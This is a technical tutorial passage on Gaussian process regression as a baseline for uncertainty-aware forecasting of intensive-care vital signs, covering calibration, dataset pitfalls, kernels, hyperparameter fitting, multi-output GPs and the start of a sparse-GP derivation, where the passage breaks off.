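# Gaussian process regression and Bayesian neural networks as baselines for uncertainty-aware forecasting of clinical time series

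## Vital-sign forecasts and their uncertainty

Vital-sign forecasting uses a patient's recent readings, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, to estimate what those readings will be minutes or hours later. For example, a hospital patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure during each heartbeat, might drift down from 125 to 110 mmHg over five hours. From those five hours of readings, a model might forecast hourly values of 104, 100 and 96 mmHg over the next three hours.

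A clinician who has only these three numbers can compare them with a threshold. *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the Royal College of Physicians' chart for spotting deterioration on hospital wards, gives two points to a systolic pressure of 91 to 100 and three points to a pressure of 90 or below. Under the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), three points for any single reading should prompt an urgent response. The forecast of 96 is above 90, so the natural decision is to continue as before.

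Now suppose that, instead of a single number, the model returns a bell curve for each hour, with standard deviations of 4, 5.5 and 7 mmHg.

| Hours ahead | Single number | 95% interval | Chance of 90 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 96–112 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 89–111 | 3% |
| 3 | 96 | 82–110 | 20% |

The third-hour forecast is still 96, but it now comes with a one-in-five chance of a pressure that needs an urgent response. A clinician might measure more often, look for bleeding, or review the patient's blood-pressure tablets, none of which does much harm if the drop never comes. If the interval had run from 93 to 99, the same forecast would have been a good reason to leave the patient alone. An interval's width matters only in relation to a decision. An interval of 120 to 160 is very wide, but it is harmless for someone worried about low pressure because all of it lies on the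 safe side. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about predictions of individual risk.

Many methods return an uncertainty score instead of an interval. In *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) contrast an "uncertainty value of 5" for a heart-rate forecast with a range of 160 to 164 beats per minute. A score can rank forecasts by reliability, but it must be converted into beats per minute before anyone can compare it with a heart-rate threshold.

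### The terms

The five hours of readings in the example are the *input window*, the recent data the model receives. A longer window usually makes forecasts more accurate. He and Chiang (2024) tried windows of 3, 9 and 18.75 hours with *TFT-multi*, a neural network that forecasts five vital signs together. On held-out patients, the average error for mean blood pressure fell from 10.1 to 8.6 to 7.4 mmHg as the window grew, but the error for respiratory rate went from 2.7 to 2.6 and then up to 4.5 breaths per minute.

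The *horizon* is how far ahead a forecast reaches, at most three hours in the example. Error generally grows with the horizon. In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) forecast 94 variables over 24 hours in five intensive-care databases. Their squared error at the last hour was 1.2 to 1.9 times the error at the first.

A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to all possible future values. The bell curve centred on 96 is one, and the 20% in the table is the area under its left tail. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) similarly uses the lower tail of the forecast for a patient's arterial pressure to calculate the risk of hypotension, or abnormally low pressure, under a proposed drug dose. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.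 The interval of 82 to 110 leaves out 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end.

*Coverage* is the share of observed values that fall inside their forecast intervals. If a model issues 1,000 heart-rate forecasts with 95% intervals and 930 of the recorded heart rates fall inside, coverage is 93%, slightly below the stated 95%. *Calibration* is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, including for 50% and 80% intervals and for each tail separately. For example, low blood pressure should occur in about a fifth of the hours for which the model gave it a 20% chance. A model can be well calibrated for some vital signs and poorly for others. *OmniTFT*, an intensive-care forecaster for eight variables, came close to its stated percentages for several of them but was further off in the upper tail of temperature.

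Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage for some patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 heart-rate forecasts are for stable patients, whose intervals contain the true value 98% of the time, and 100 are for unstable patients, whose intervals contain it 68% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 95%, but the intervals are less reliable for the unstable patients, who need the closest monitoring.

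Two kinds of uncertainty determine the width of a forecast interval. *Noise uncertainty*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is spread in the outcome that more training data would not remove. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines it as what remains when even the best possible function, learned from unlimited samples, fails to predict the outcome perfectly. For example, if a patient coughs or turns over in the next minute, their heart rate will jump in a way that could not have been predicted from any amount of earlier data. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data would reduce it. A model trained on only two patients with a heart pump has little basis for predicting a third one's blood pressure.

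In principle, noise uncertainty and model uncertainty call for different responses. De Jong and colleagues explain that when noise uncertainty is high, a second opinion on the same recording should not help, but a new recording or an additional test might. When model uncertainty is high, a clinician's reading of the data can improve on the model's. They also warn that current methods cannot reliably separate the two in classification tasks, so clinicians should not yet act on the distinction.

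Dropping input features also turns model uncertainty into noise. Among the time-varying inputs to He and Chiang's network, drugs that raise blood pressure had the most weight in the forecasts. A model given only past vital signs has to treat the pressure jump after a dose change as noise, although a nurse at the bedside could have predicted it.

### What a baseline is for

A *baseline* is an established method that researchers run on the same data as a new one for comparison. An average error of 7 mmHg is hard to judge without one, because it could be excellent for unstable patients an hour ahead and poor for stable patients a minute ahead. A badly chosen or poorly tuned baseline makes the new method look better than it is. For example, Fracarolli and Riezler combined 14 forecasting models, with separate weights for each variable, and cut squared error by 6.1 to 11.0% against the best single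 model. They then added gradient-boosted trees, a method that sums many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The trees used only seven hand-made summaries of each variable's recent past, yet they beat the strongest neural network on all five databases. The combined forecast's advantage over the trees was 2.9 to 5.9%, roughly half the earlier margin.

Even simpler baselines can be hard to beat. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, trained a neural network to forecast when vital signs would cross a set level, and compared it with the patient's last measured value. The network did better in 11 of 12 settings on the database used for training, but on a second database it did better in only one of nine and worse in two. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) reports similar concerns that the good scores of a commercial predictor, the Hypotension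 Prediction Index, come largely from the patient's current blood pressure. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) calls current pressure a necessary benchmark.

Two older methods often serve as baselines for forecasting with uncertainty. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean and a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A GP fitted to training data gives a bell curve for each new input window, and the curve is narrower where the training data contain many similar windows. A *Bayesian neural network* (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Running it several times, with newly drawn weights each time, gives a set of forecasts whose spread reflects model uncertainty.

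### Two intensive-care datasets

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with newer ones on two public datasets from PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings. The first is the original MIMIC Database, collected from bedside monitors in the 1990s and far smaller than its successors MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The second comes from a 2012 PhysioNet competition. In both, a *case* is one input window and the values that follow it.

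| | MIMIC | PhysioNet 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, as stated | 121 | 2,485 |
| Readings | one per minute | one per hour |
| Signals | systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation | systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, heart rate, urine output |
| Input window | past 5 minutes | past 5 hours |
| Horizons | 1, 2 and 3 minutes | 1, 2 and 3 hours |
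| Training cases | 38,769 | 11,608 |
| Validation cases | 8,765 | 1,244 |
| Test cases | 12,032 | 12,253 |

The figure of 121 needs correcting because it is the number of recordings, which come from 90 people, according to PhysioNet's *The MIMIC Database*. Wang and colleagues kept only the 57 recordings that had all six signals. This loss is unsurprising because, according to PhysioNet, the variables measured depended on the care each patient needed. All 59,566 MIMIC cases therefore come from 57 recordings, about 1,045 from each. Randomly splitting the recordings 70/10/20% puts about 40 in training, 6 in validation and 11 in testing.

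The 2012 competition drew on 12,000 intensive-care stays and released the first 48 hours of each, according to PhysioNet. Wang and colleagues chose the five signals with the fewest missing values, and took training and validation cases from the competition's set A and test cases from set B. They rescaled MIMIC by standard deviations from the mean and PhysioNet 2012 by the range between minimum and maximum, so an error of 0.1 represents a different amount in each dataset.

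### Why clinical series are hard

Hospital measurements are unevenly spaced in time because staff take them as needed. In 400 stays that Li and colleagues examined, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, while recorded creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%. Fracarolli and Riezler arranged their databases as a grid of variables by hours and found a measurement in only 8.8 to 18.6% of the cells.

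Gaps between measurements are informative, since sicker patients are measured more often and doctors often order laboratory tests because something already looks wrong. Patharkar, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive modeling of biomedical temporal data in healthcare applications*, review the usual ways of handling missing data and find a drawback in each. Deleting incomplete records discards data that may already be scarce, filling gaps with a mean or median ignores the order of events, and averaging into fixed time slots blurs fast changes. A simple alternative is to give the model the length of the gap as an input. Fracarolli and Riezler did this with their trees, using the number of hours since the last real observation as one of the seven summaries, and they think it partly explains why the trees did well on rarely measured variables.

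Wang and colleagues dropped every row with a missing value. With their window and horizons, a complete 48-hour record would yield about 40 cases, but their PhysioNet 2012 data average ten per patient. The models therefore train and test only on hours when staff recorded all five signals, which probably over-represents closely monitored patients. Good coverage on those hours is weak evidence of good coverage on the others.

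Patients also differ in lasting ways. A systolic pressure of 105 may be ordinary for one person and a steep fall for another who usually runs at 160. *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness* reports that intensive-care units most commonly define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, and notes growing support for setting the target patient by patient. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such differences. They matched each patient with the other patient whose first six hours were most similar according to their network, then predicted threshold crossings from the last measured value of one or the other. The patient's own value did better by 0.115 to 0.188 in the area under the ROC curve, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on 40 recordings has data from at most 40 people, even if the recordings supply thousands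 of cases, so its model uncertainty about the next person should be large.

Those thousands of cases overstate the evidence because their windows overlap. In minute-level data, the window ending at 10:05 and the one ending at 10:06 share all but one of their readings, so the second adds almost no new information. The 12,032 MIMIC test cases provide closer to 11 patients' worth of evidence, and one patient with an unusual heart rhythm could shift the average result. Overlap can also cause leakage. If a researcher shuffles the windows and splits them at random, nearly every test case has a near-copy in the training data. A GP forecasts by similarity, so its forecasts would look accurate and its confidence justified. Splitting by patient prevents this. Fracarolli and Riezler split this way wherever a database let them link a person's admissions, and they ran their significance tests over whole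 stays instead of single windows.

Wang and colleagues also report splitting by patient. However, their count of 121 "patients" matches PhysioNet's count of recordings, so they may have split the MIMIC data by recording instead, which could put one person's recordings on both sides of the split.

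## How Gaussian process regression produces a forecast with uncertainty

A GP can serve as a probability distribution over all the curves that a single patient's heart rate might follow. GP regression gives more weight to the curves that pass close to the recorded readings. The average of the reweighted curves is the forecast, and their spread is the uncertainty. A short matrix formula gives both exactly, without sampling any curves.

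### The prior and the kernel

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For heart rate, the variables are the values $f(x)$ of the underlying curve at every hour $x$, past and future. Researchers usually subtract the average from the data and set the mean function to zero, so a value of 5 means 5 beats per minute above average. The kernel $k(x,x')$ then determines the rest of the distribution, which is called the *prior* because it describes the curve before any readings are included.

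The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The *signal variance* $\sigma_f^2$ controls how far the curve varies from its mean. With a value of 100, the curve typically varies by about 10 beats per minute. The *length-scale* $\ell$ controls how quickly the curve can change. If it is one hour, the correlation between two heart rates is 0.61 when they are one hour apart, 0.14 at two hours and 0.01 at three.

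Curves drawn from this kernel are extremely smooth, and few bedside signals are. The Matérn kernels allow rougher curves. With $r = |x-x'|$, the two usual versions are

$$k_{3/2} = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell}, \qquad k_{5/2} = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}$$

Curves from the 3/2 version have a slope everywhere, but the slope can change abruptly. The 5/2 version is one step smoother.

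A monitor's reading $y$ also differs a little from the curve $f(x)$, so the model is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The signal variance, length-scale and noise variance are the model's *hyperparameters*.

### A forecast by hand

Suppose a patient's heart rate was 4 beats per minute above its mean at hour 1 and 8 above at hour 2. The signal variance is 100, the noise variance is 4, the length-scale is one hour, and the kernel is the squared exponential. The formulas for the curve's mean and variance at a new time $x_*$ are

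$$\bar f_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the two readings, $K$ holds the kernel values between the times of those readings, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the kernel values between those times and the new one. For hour 3,

$$K+\sigma_n^2 I = \begin{pmatrix}104 & 60.7\\ 60.7 & 104\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{k}_* = \begin{pmatrix}13.5\\ 60.7\end{pmatrix}$$

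Multiplying the inverse matrix by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives a weight for each reading, −0.32 for hour 1 and 0.77 for hour 2. The forecast is 0.77 × 8 − 0.32 × 4, or about 4.9 beats above the mean. The prior variance is 100. Using the two readings with the same weights reduces this by 0.77 × 60.7 − 0.32 × 13.5 = 42.3, which leaves 57.7 for the curve. A new reading also has noise with variance 4, so its variance is 61.7 and its standard deviation is 7.9. The 95% interval for the new reading runs from 10.5 beats below the mean to 20.3 above.

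| Time of forecast | Mean | Standard deviation of the curve | Standard deviation of a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2, repeat reading | 7.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Hour 3 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Hour 4 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Hour 5 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The heart rate rose by 4 beats between the readings, but the forecast falls back to the mean within about three hours, and its standard deviation grows to 10.2, the square root of 100 + 4. By then the two readings no longer affect the forecast, which is the same as the prior. With the same hyperparameters, the Matérn 3/2 kernel falls back faster, and its forecast at hour 3 is 3.7 beats above the mean, with a standard deviation of 9.0.

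The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. The standard algorithm in *Regression* returns the variance of the curve, and the user has to add the noise variance to get an interval for a reading. Omitting the noise hardly matters at hour 5, but for the repeat reading at hour 2, a nominal 95% interval without it would contain only about 83% of readings. A baseline with this bug would look overconfident at short horizons because of the implementation, not the GP.

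### Learning the hyperparameters

The example took its hyperparameters as given. In practice, researchers usually choose the values that maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the training readings after averaging over all curves. With $K_y = K+\sigma_n^2 I$ and $n$ readings, it is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K_y| \;-\; \tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

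The first term measures how well the readings fit the pattern implied by the kernel. The second term penalizes complexity. A flexible kernel spreads its probability over many possible sets of readings, so the determinant $|K_y|$ is large and each particular set gets less probability. The third term is a constant.

For the two heart-rate readings, the terms at three length-scales are:

| Length-scale | Fit | Complexity penalty | Total, with the constant |
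|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 hours | −0.38 | −4.64 | −6.87 |
| 1 hour | −0.31 | −4.44 | −6.59 |
| 3 hours | −0.61 | −3.77 | −6.21 |

According to LMU Munich's teaching slides, the fit tends to worsen as the length-scale grows, because the model becomes less flexible. Here the three-hour curve fits worst but has the highest total, because its penalty is much smaller. If the first reading had been 8 below the mean instead of 4 above, the order would reverse, with totals of −7.10, −7.75 and −12.41, because a curve that changes slowly cannot easily swing by 16 beats in an hour.

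Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes this trade-off as an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting. This is a fair description when there are plenty of data and few hyperparameters. Here there are only two readings, and the length-scale with the best total in the table makes them less than twice as probable as the one with the worst total does, so the data barely distinguish a length-scale of 20 minutes from one of three hours.

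### Whether the data can reveal the noise level

De Jong and colleagues state in their biosignal review that in GP regression the noise level must be known or assumed, and "cannot be learned from the data". This matters for a baseline because the noise variance sets the minimum width of every prediction interval. Suppose readings scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 8 beats, and a researcher who accepts the claim assumes it is 2. Even with a perfect estimate of the curve, the model's 95% intervals would contain only about 38% of readings.

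The noise variance appears in the log marginal likelihood, so an optimiser can fit it along with the other hyperparameters. TU Delft's *Empirical Bayes*, a course text, maximises the likelihood over signal size, length-scale and noise together. *Regression* tests the fit on points generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the length-scale was fixed at 0.3 and the other hyperparameters were refitted, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005, because the curve could bend enough to pass through every point. When the length-scale was fixed at 3, the estimate rose to 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than in either of these fits.

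Gaussian process regression cannot separate noise from signal in some sets of readings. With hourly readings and a length-scale of 0.3 hours, for example, neighbouring readings are almost uncorrelated, so only the sum of the signal and noise variances affects the likelihood. A signal variance of 100 with a noise variance of 4 therefore explains the data as well as an even split of 52 and 52. The two models give the same forecast an hour ahead, but their forecasts differ six minutes after a reading of 8 above the mean. The low-noise model forecasts 7.3 above the mean, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and the other forecasts 3.8, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Including readings that are close together compared with the length-scale solves the problem. Minute-by-minute monitor data usually have plenty of these, but hourly charts may not.

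A plain GP also learns a single noise level for all inputs, so it cannot account for some hours or patients being noisier than others unless someone adds a model of how the noise varies.

### Time as the input, or the recent window

The worked example used time as the input and one patient's own readings as the training data, so a forecast for hour 3 is a query at $x = 3$. This setup works with irregular measurements without filling in gaps, because the kernel accepts any pair of times.

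The alternative is to use the recent window as the input and to train across patients. For the PhysioNet 2012 data, five hourly readings of five signals form a point with 25 coordinates, and the output is, for example, heart rate one hour later. The kernel then compares windows instead of times, usually with a separate length-scale for each coordinate:

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\sum_d \frac{(x_d-x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\right)$$

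A very long length-scale removes a coordinate's influence, because differences in that coordinate no longer affect the covariance. *Regression* notes that its authors normally use GPs with general inputs instead of time. Their example predicts the torque at a robot arm's joint from 21 measurements, with 44,484 training cases. The GP's squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the torque, compared with 7.5% for linear regression. An exact GP required too much computation at that size, so they used an approximation. An exact GP has the same problem with the 38,769 MIMIC training cases.

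The formulas are the same in both forms, but the variance of the curve has a different meaning in each. With time as the input, it is uncertainty about this patient's future values. More past readings reduce it only up to a point. Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel above, a perfect, continuous record of the heart rate up to hour 2 would lower the standard deviation for a reading at hour 3 only from 9.0 to 8.4. More patients would help only by improving the hyperparameters. Most of this variance is therefore noise uncertainty in the sense of the first section, even though it appears in the GP formula as variance of the curve.

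With the window as the input, the variance of the curve measures uncertainty about the average outcome for patients with similar recent readings. This is model uncertainty, and more training cases reduce it. With a signal variance of 100 and a noise variance of 4, the standard deviation of the curve is 2.0 beats after one training case with an identical window, 0.6 after 10 and 0.2 after 100. The noise variance now has to cover everything the window does not reveal, including coughs, dose changes and lasting differences between patients, so its fitted value will usually be far larger than the variance of the sensor's error.

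This second form has a weakness on clinical data because the formula treats the noise in each training case as independent, which is wrong when windows overlap. A hundred near-identical windows from one patient therefore shrink the model uncertainty as much as similar windows from a hundred patients would. A GP trained on 40 recordings can then give very low model uncertainty about the average outcome for a type of window that came from only one patient.

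### Volatility does not widen the interval

In both forms, the variance formula contains the inputs but not the readings $\mathbf{y}$. *Regression* notes that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. Suppose the patient in the example had gone from 30 beats below the mean at hour 1 to 30 above at hour 2. The forecast for hour 3 would be 33 above the mean, but its standard deviation would still be 7.9. A clinician would be much less sure about this patient than about the one who went from 4 to 8.

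If time is the input, all patients have readings at the same five hours, and they share one set of hyperparameters, then every patient gets an interval of the same width at a given horizon. These intervals can have good average coverage, but their widths can't be used to tell which patients' forecasts to trust. The widths vary somewhat when patients are measured at different times, because a patient with a recent reading gets a narrower interval than one whose last reading is hours old.

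A window-based GP does somewhat better because it takes the readings in the window as inputs. An erratic window may lie far from the training cases and so get a wider interval, but only because such windows are rare. If erratic windows are common in the training data, the GP will give them the same narrow interval as calm ones, even if their outcomes scatter twice as widely.

Refitting the hyperparameters for each patient is one way to make the forecast's uncertainty reflect that patient's volatility, because a patient with large swings gets a larger signal variance or a shorter length-scale. Cheng, Darnell and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Multi-Output Gaussian Processes for Medical Time Series Prediction*, updated the kernel after every new reading from a patient. This improved the coverage of 95% intervals, compared with a fixed population kernel, for all 24 signals in three groups of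 hospital patients and for 18 of the 24 in an intensive-care group.

### Choosing the kernel

Refitting for each patient brings back the problem of too few readings. Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, studied this problem on 2,654 monthly and quarterly series from two forecasting competitions, most with around 100 observations or fewer. They used time as the input and summed several kernels so that the model could represent a linear trend, a yearly cycle and slower irregular movements. Fitting can effectively remove a component that a series does not need by shrinking its variance towards zero.

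They then compared two ways of fitting the same kernel. One maximised the marginal likelihood alone, and the other multiplied it by a prior for each hyperparameter, including the noise variance, to penalise implausible values. They learned the priors from 350 other series. They evaluated the whole predictive distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. On the quarterly series from the older competition, the GP with priors had the best median score, 0.39, followed by two standard statistical methods, ARIMA at 0.44 and exponential smoothing at 0.47. The GP without priors was worst, at 0.59.

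These series are not clinical, but a patient with 20 hourly readings gives the optimiser even less data. The result also limits Rasmussen's point about overfitting, because maximising the marginal likelihood did not protect a kernel with many hyperparameters from overfitting short series. A researcher who fits a GP to each patient should therefore first learn priors from the training patients, or the baseline may lose to methods that a good GP would beat.

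Corani and colleagues also note that a squared exponential kernel cannot extrapolate more than about one length-scale beyond the data, which is why the worked forecast returned to the mean so quickly. With a periodic kernel, the model can forecast a daily rhythm further ahead. Cheng and colleagues found a component with a period of 24 to 25 hours in all three of their hospital groups.

Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, take the idea of learning from past series further and drop the kernel formula altogether. Given $S$ past series $f_1,\dots,f_S$, they estimate the prior directly:

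$$m_S(x) = \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^S f_i(x), \qquad k_S(x,x') = \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^S \big(f_i(x)-m_S(x)\big)\big(f_i(x')-m_S(x')\big)$$

The mean at each time is the average of the past series' values at that time, and the covariance between two times is the average product of the series' deviations from the mean at those times. For the PhysioNet 2012 task, a researcher could cut the training records into eight-hour pieces, with five hours observed and three to forecast, and compute an 8 × 8 covariance matrix for each signal. The forecast for a new patient uses the same formulas as the worked example. When past series have readings at different times, Lin and colleagues alternate between estimating the missing values and updating the mean and covariance.

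They tested the method on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting datasets, by ranking 16 models on the continuous ranked probability score. The average ranks were:

| Model | All datasets | Healthcare datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GP with squared exponential kernel | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Last observed value | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| ARIMA | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| Empirical GP | 7.6 | 5.2 |
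| PatchTST, the best neural network | 3.1 | 4.8 |

On healthcare data, the plain GP ranked below simply repeating the last observed value, so beating only this GP is weak evidence for a new method. The Empirical GP did far better, ranking ahead of four of the eight neural networks overall, but in healthcare it was indistinguishable from ARIMA and exponential smoothing, given standard errors of 1.4 to 1.7 ranks. Lin and colleagues expect the Empirical GP to perform poorly when past series are scarce, and large pretrained models to do better when data are abundant. The learned covariance can make some hours more variable than others, but once it is fixed, the forecast variance does not depend on the values of the patient's readings.

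### Several signals at once

The GPs described so far each forecast a single signal. A patient's heart rate also carries information about their blood pressure, and a multi-output GP uses this information by defining covariances between signals as well as between times.

Cheng and colleagues built an early large version, MedGP, for 24 vital signs and laboratory tests in 8,043 patients. Each patient had their own GP with time as the input. The covariance between signal $d$ at time $t$ and signal $d'$ at time $t'$ was

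$$\sum_{q=1}^{Q} b_{q,dd'}\,\kappa_q(t-t')$$

Each $\kappa_q$ is a pattern in time, such as a daily cycle or a slow drift, and the weight $b_{q,dd'}$ measures how strongly the two signals share it. With five patterns, the model had 1,114 hyperparameters per patient, which matches 1,090 for the kernel plus one noise variance for each signal. A prior that pushed most weights towards zero kept this number manageable.

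MedGP predicted each new reading from earlier ones. In the sepsis, heart failure and cancer groups, it had significantly lower error than separate GPs on 18, 21 and 22 of the 24 signals. In the intensive-care group, it beat separate GPs on 19 signals but beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value on only 14. The test was also easier than true forecasting, because the model could use other signals measured at the same time as the target. The gains were among the clearest for haemoglobin and haematocrit, which both depend on the number of red blood cells. On the vital signs of the three hospital groups, an older method that fits a flexible average curve for each type of patient did better than MedGP. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this method is better suited to signals whose behaviour changes over time. MedGP's kernel assumes stable behaviour, and for sepsis they tested it only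 on the recovery stage.

*Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series* (Lerner, Feydy and colleagues, 2026) presents StructGP, which represents each signal as random noise smoothed by a bell-shaped filter. The model also lets some signals receive the filtered noise of others. These links form a graph without loops, and a penalty during training removes most of them. One learned link joined higher blood pressure to lower doses of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The drug acts within minutes and the data are hourly, so the link reflects staff reducing the dose as the pressure recovers. Links in the graph describe patterns of care as well as physiology, and Lerner and colleagues do not claim that they are causal.

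StructGP was tested on 1,008 intensive-care stays with septic shock, a severe infection that causes dangerously low blood pressure. The models used 18 hours of data to forecast norepinephrine dose, creatinine and mean blood pressure over the next six hours. Errors are root mean squared errors (RMSE) on a standardised scale, where always forecasting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Signals used | Average RMSE | RMSE, mean blood pressure | Coverage of 95% intervals |
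|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GPs | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Joint GP, no restrictions on links | 3 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 96% |
| StructGP | 3 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 97% |
| StructGP, noise fitted per signal | 3 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 96% |
| Joint GP, no restrictions on links | 18 | 3.02 | 2.97 | 84% |
| StructGP | 18 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 96% |
| GraFITi, a neural network | 18 | 0.62 | 0.84 | not reported |

The improvement from 0.88 to 0.68 came almost entirely from creatinine, whose error fell from 0.94 to 0.44, and to a lesser extent from norepinephrine. For mean blood pressure, the only vital sign among the three, StructGP with three signals was no better than a separate GP, and both were only slightly better than forecasting the average. Blood pressure forecasts improved once each signal had its own fitted noise variance, further evidence that the data can inform the noise level. A baseline that shares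 one noise variance across several vital signs is therefore probably weaker than it needs to be.

With 18 signals, the joint GP's RMSE of 3.02 was three times worse than forecasting the average, so the model had failed to fit. Lerner and colleagues attribute the failure to its 306 possible links between signals, compared with six when there were only three signals. The comparison is good evidence that a large joint GP needs restrictions, but weak evidence of how much better StructGP is than a competent alternative. Separate GPs ignore the added signals, so their RMSE would have stayed near 0.88. The result also shows that a failed fit can make a GP baseline both inaccurate and overconfident, and a report could easily mistake the 84% coverage for a weakness of GPs in general.

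The advantage shrinks at longer horizons. When the models used the first 24 hours of a stay to forecast up to six days ahead, StructGP had an average RMSE of 1.04 and a coverage of 91%. An extension that lets groups of patients share a typical course had an RMSE of 0.97 and a coverage of 93%, and GraFITi had an RMSE of 0.95. All three models are close in accuracy to simply forecasting the average.

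Lerner and colleagues also ran StructGP on all 12,000 stays of the PhysioNet 2012 competition, forecasting 41 variables over the second day from the first. Its best version had a mean absolute error 6% above GraFITi's and a mean squared error 41% above, so it made more large errors. But on the third of forecasts with the smallest GP variance, StructGP's absolute error was slightly lower than GraFITi's, 0.0246 against 0.0253. The variance helped identify reliable forecasts in this dataset, where both the variables and the timing of measurements differ widely. In a dataset where every case has the same complete window, the variance of a time-based GP would not distinguish between patients.

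## Building a sparse Gaussian process baseline

An exact GP trained on the 38,769 MIMIC windows needs a matrix of about 1.5 billion kernel values, and fitting the hyperparameters requires factorising it again at every step. Sparse Gaussian process regression (SGPR), introduced in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2009), summarises the training cases with a much smaller set of inducing points. Its forecasts are almost the same as the exact GP's if there are enough of these points, but too few make its intervals wide and nearly identical across patients, so a newer method can beat it easily. Neither case produces an error message, so whoever builds the baseline has to check that it has enough points.

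### From training cases to inducing points

*Inducing points* are $M$ inputs, far fewer than the $N$ training cases, at which the approximation represents the curve's values. Each one is a point in time if the model's input is time, or an example window, such as five hours of steadily falling pressure, if the input is the recent window.

Let $\mathbf{u}$ hold the curve's values at the inducing points and $\mathbf{f}$ its values at the training inputs. Given $\mathbf{u}$, the GP prior makes $\mathbf{f}$ Gaussian, with

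$$\text{mean } K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{u}, \qquad \text{covariance } K-Q, \qquad Q = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}$$

Here $K_{uu}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points, $K_{fu}$ those between training inputs and inducing points, and $K$ those between training inputs. The matrix $Q$ is the part of the prior covariance that the inducing points account for. Its rank is at most $M$, so computing with it is fast. Each diagonal entry $k_{ii}-q_{ii}$ of $K-Q$ is the prior variance at training case $i$ that the inducing points don't account for. It is zero at an inducing point and rises to the full signal variance far from all of them.

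SGPR assumes that the readings affect the rest of the curve only through $\mathbf{u}$. The approximate posterior is therefore $p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{u})\,q(\mathbf{u})$, where the first factor comes unchanged from the prior and the second is a distribution to be chosen. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, measures how far this is from the exact posterior. It is also the gap between the log marginal likelihood and the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

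$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \text{ELBO} + \text{KL}$$

Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. With the hyperparameters fixed, raising the ELBO brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior.

Titsias, in *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, an extended version of the 2009 paper, starts from

$$\text{ELBO} = \int p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{u})\,q(\mathbf{u})\,\log\frac{p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{f})\,p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{u})\,p(\mathbf{u})}{p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{u})\,q(\mathbf{u})}\,d\mathbf{f}\,d\mathbf{u}$$

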